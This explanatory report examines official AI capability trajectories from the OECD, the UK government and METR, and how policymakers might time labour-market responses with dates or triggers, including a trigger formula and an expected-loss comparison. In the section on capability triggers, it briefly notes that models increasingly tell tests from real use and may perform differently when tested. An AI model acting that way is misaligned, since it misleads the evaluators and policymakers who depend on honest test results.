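The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has published the most explicit official curves. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) describes four trajectories, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also uses. The OECD paper treats all four as plausible and assigns them no probabilities. The table applies its assumptions to GPT-5's 50% horizon of 137 minutes in August 2025, with a first doubling time of seven months.

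| Trajectory | What happens to doubling times | Horizon in October 2026 | One-month horizon (730 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Growth stops after one doubling | 4.6 hours | never |
| Progress slows | Each is 30% longer than the last | 7.8 hours | about 2041 |
| Progress continues | Always seven months | 9.1 hours | mid-2030 |
| Progress accelerates | Each is 10% shorter than the last | 10 hours | early 2029 |

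By fall 2026, all four curves looked too slow for software. The best models could finish some tasks that take a person a working week, while even the accelerating curve gives a time horizon of 10 hours, or about 15 on METR's enlarged task suite. The paper's evidence ended in October 2025, and every curve starts at the long-run growth rate, even though horizons had been growing faster since 2024. A planner who treated the four curves as the full range of possibilities would have been surprised within a year.

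Hobbs and colleagues call the exact numbers illustrative, and they relied more on expert interviews than on these curves. They also show that their fastest trajectory is sensitive to how much each doubling speeds up. AI that matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks would arrive in 2027 if each doubling were 30% faster than the last, in 2034 if it were 3% faster, and in 2037 on a plain exponential. They use a calendar month as their month-long task. AI would reach tasks that take a working month more than a year earlier on the seven-month curve.

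The British scenarios came out in June 2026 and group five futures into three capability trajectories: slower progress, continued progress and take-off. They don't give probabilities either. The Government Office for Science cites METR's seven-month doubling time and figures for 2024 to 2026 that work out to a doubling every three months, but it doesn't simply extend either trend. In the middle trajectory, AI can do most tasks of a remote worker by 2030, including some that take a month or longer. METR's trend reaches month-long software tasks by early 2028 even at the seven-month pace, so the scenario leaves some room for real work to lag behind benchmarks.

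None of the five British futures includes a plateau in AI capability. Even the lowest capability score stands for systems "substantially more capable than those available today". When the Department of Health and Social Care adapted the scenarios for its own planning, it treated high capability as a given and used only the three faster futures. It reasoned that the strategic question for health care is how the country deploys advanced AI, not whether it will exist. These futures are useful for testing whether hospitals are ready for rapid change, but they can't show which plans would waste money if progress stopped. This matters because regulatory approval, integration and training often delay widespread use of a successful diagnostic system by three to five years.

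The Government Office for Science recommends testing a policy against all five futures and looking for actions that help in more than one. It also suggests identifying signs that one of them is becoming real, which can serve as triggers for action.

### Dates and triggers

A date-based rule takes effect on a fixed day, as the EU's duties do. A trigger-based rule takes effect when a measurement crosses a threshold. Anthropic's framework is mostly of this second type and uses the US unemployment rate. At about 5%, it recommends preparation, such as investment accounts and wage insurance. At about 10%, it adds longer unemployment benefits and regulations to slow displacement, which would have to apply to all companies equally. Above historical peaks, it considers new taxes and permanent income support. (Anthropic sells the technology in question, so its views on when to slow it down aren't disinterested.)

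Triggers save money if progress levels off, because the costly measures never start. They also depend less on forecasts, but they don't remove the need for an assumed pace. Suppose a rule must be in force before AI reaches a horizon H. If measurement takes m months, the response takes L months and the doubling time is d, planners should set the trigger at

trigger = H / 2^((m + L)/d)

Suppose H is a working month, or 167 hours. Suppose also that measurement takes six months, roughly the gap between METR's May 2026 estimate and its next large update, and that the response takes eight months, as the EU's amendment did. If the doubling time is seven months, the trigger should be 42 hours. If the doubling time is 3.6 months, the trigger should be 11 hours, which Claude Opus 4.6 had already passed in February 2026.

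Legislators can shorten the response by approving it in advance. If the response takes one month instead of eight, the trigger rises to 84 hours on the slower curve and 43 on the faster one. This is the best argument for what *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* calls "self-activating triggers". It also supports the advice in GovAI's *Addressing the U.S. Labor Market Impacts of Advanced AI* to collect frequent data on AI use and job transitions and develop frameworks for a rapid response. But for a chip plant that takes four years to build, no plausible trigger gives enough warning on a fast curve, so planners have to commit based on a forecast.

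### How triggers fail

The US already has a trigger that extends unemployment benefits when a state's unemployment is high. According to Anthropic, it can take effect late and unevenly, and Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency extensions. Delay could be especially harmful with AI because job losses may come in bursts. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* cites research suggesting that up to 90% of automation-related job losses happen in the first year of recessions. Unemployment could therefore stay low through years of exponential AI progress, then jump for reasons that have little to do with the latest models.

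A trigger can also be based on the wrong measure. In the most disruptive scenario of Dynan and colleagues, AI permanently eliminates many jobs, but unemployment rises by only 2 percentage points. The share of adults in the labor force falls by 4 points, and people who stop looking for work don't count as unemployed. Starting from 5%, unemployment would reach 7%, which is too low to trigger the response Anthropic recommends at 10%. Anthropic also recommends watching participation, wages and labor's share of income, and this example suggests that at least one of them should be able to trigger the response on its own.

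Capability triggers also have problems. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* recommends METR's chart to policymakers who have time for only one indicator. But the old task suite couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so a 42-hour trigger would have been useless. Even the estimate for Opus 4.6 was so uncertain that a 24-hour trigger might have fired several months early or late. Models may also perform differently when tested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that they distinguish tests from real use more often than they did a year earlier.

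Official assessments can be too slow as well. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explain that they began publishing updates between editions of the safety report because one edition a year wasn't enough.

One remedy is to count a threshold as crossed when evaluators can't rule it out. Several developers did something similar in 2025, adding safeguards to new models because they couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. This rule causes more false alarms, so it works best when the first response takes little effort and is easy to reverse.

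### When an unlikely curve should decide

Planners can compare the expected losses from each policy instead of preparing for the curve they think most likely. In this invented example, a government gives exponential progress a 20% chance, slowing progress 50% and leveling off 30%. Losses are in billions of dollars and include wasted preparation and damage that the government fails to prevent.

| Choice | Exponential (20%) | Slowing (50%) | Leveling off (30%) | Expected loss |
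|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait until the damage is visible | 100 | 10 | 0 | 25 |
| Prepare now, expand at a trigger | 35 | 12 | 8 | 15.4 |
| Start the full program now | 15 | 40 | 45 | 36.5 |

Waiting is the best choice under two curves with a combined probability of 80%, but preparing has the lowest expected loss. The government's expected loss from waiting is 25 billion, of which 20 billion comes from the possibility of exponential progress.

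The government doesn't need to know the exact probability of exponential progress. If the other two curves keep their relative odds, waiting is best when that probability is below about 6%, preparing and using a trigger is best between about 6% and 61%, and the full program is best above that. The economists in the Chicago Fed survey gave rapid progress by 2030 a 14% chance. Their definition doesn't match this example, but a forecaster with that estimate would still prepare. Although official bodies refuse to assign probabilities, a department can ask whether it is confident that the chance is below 6%, which is much easier than estimating it.

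This result holds only if preparation is cheap. If the groundwork cost $20 billion more on every curve, waiting would be better at these odds. An unlikely curve is therefore enough reason to modernize a claims system, but not to introduce a $5 trillion basic income.

If growth is exponential, the trigger might also fire too late to help. The government would then lose 108 billion, the full damage plus the 8 billion spent on groundwork. Preparing would still have a lower expected loss than waiting unless the trigger fired too late more than about two-thirds of the time.
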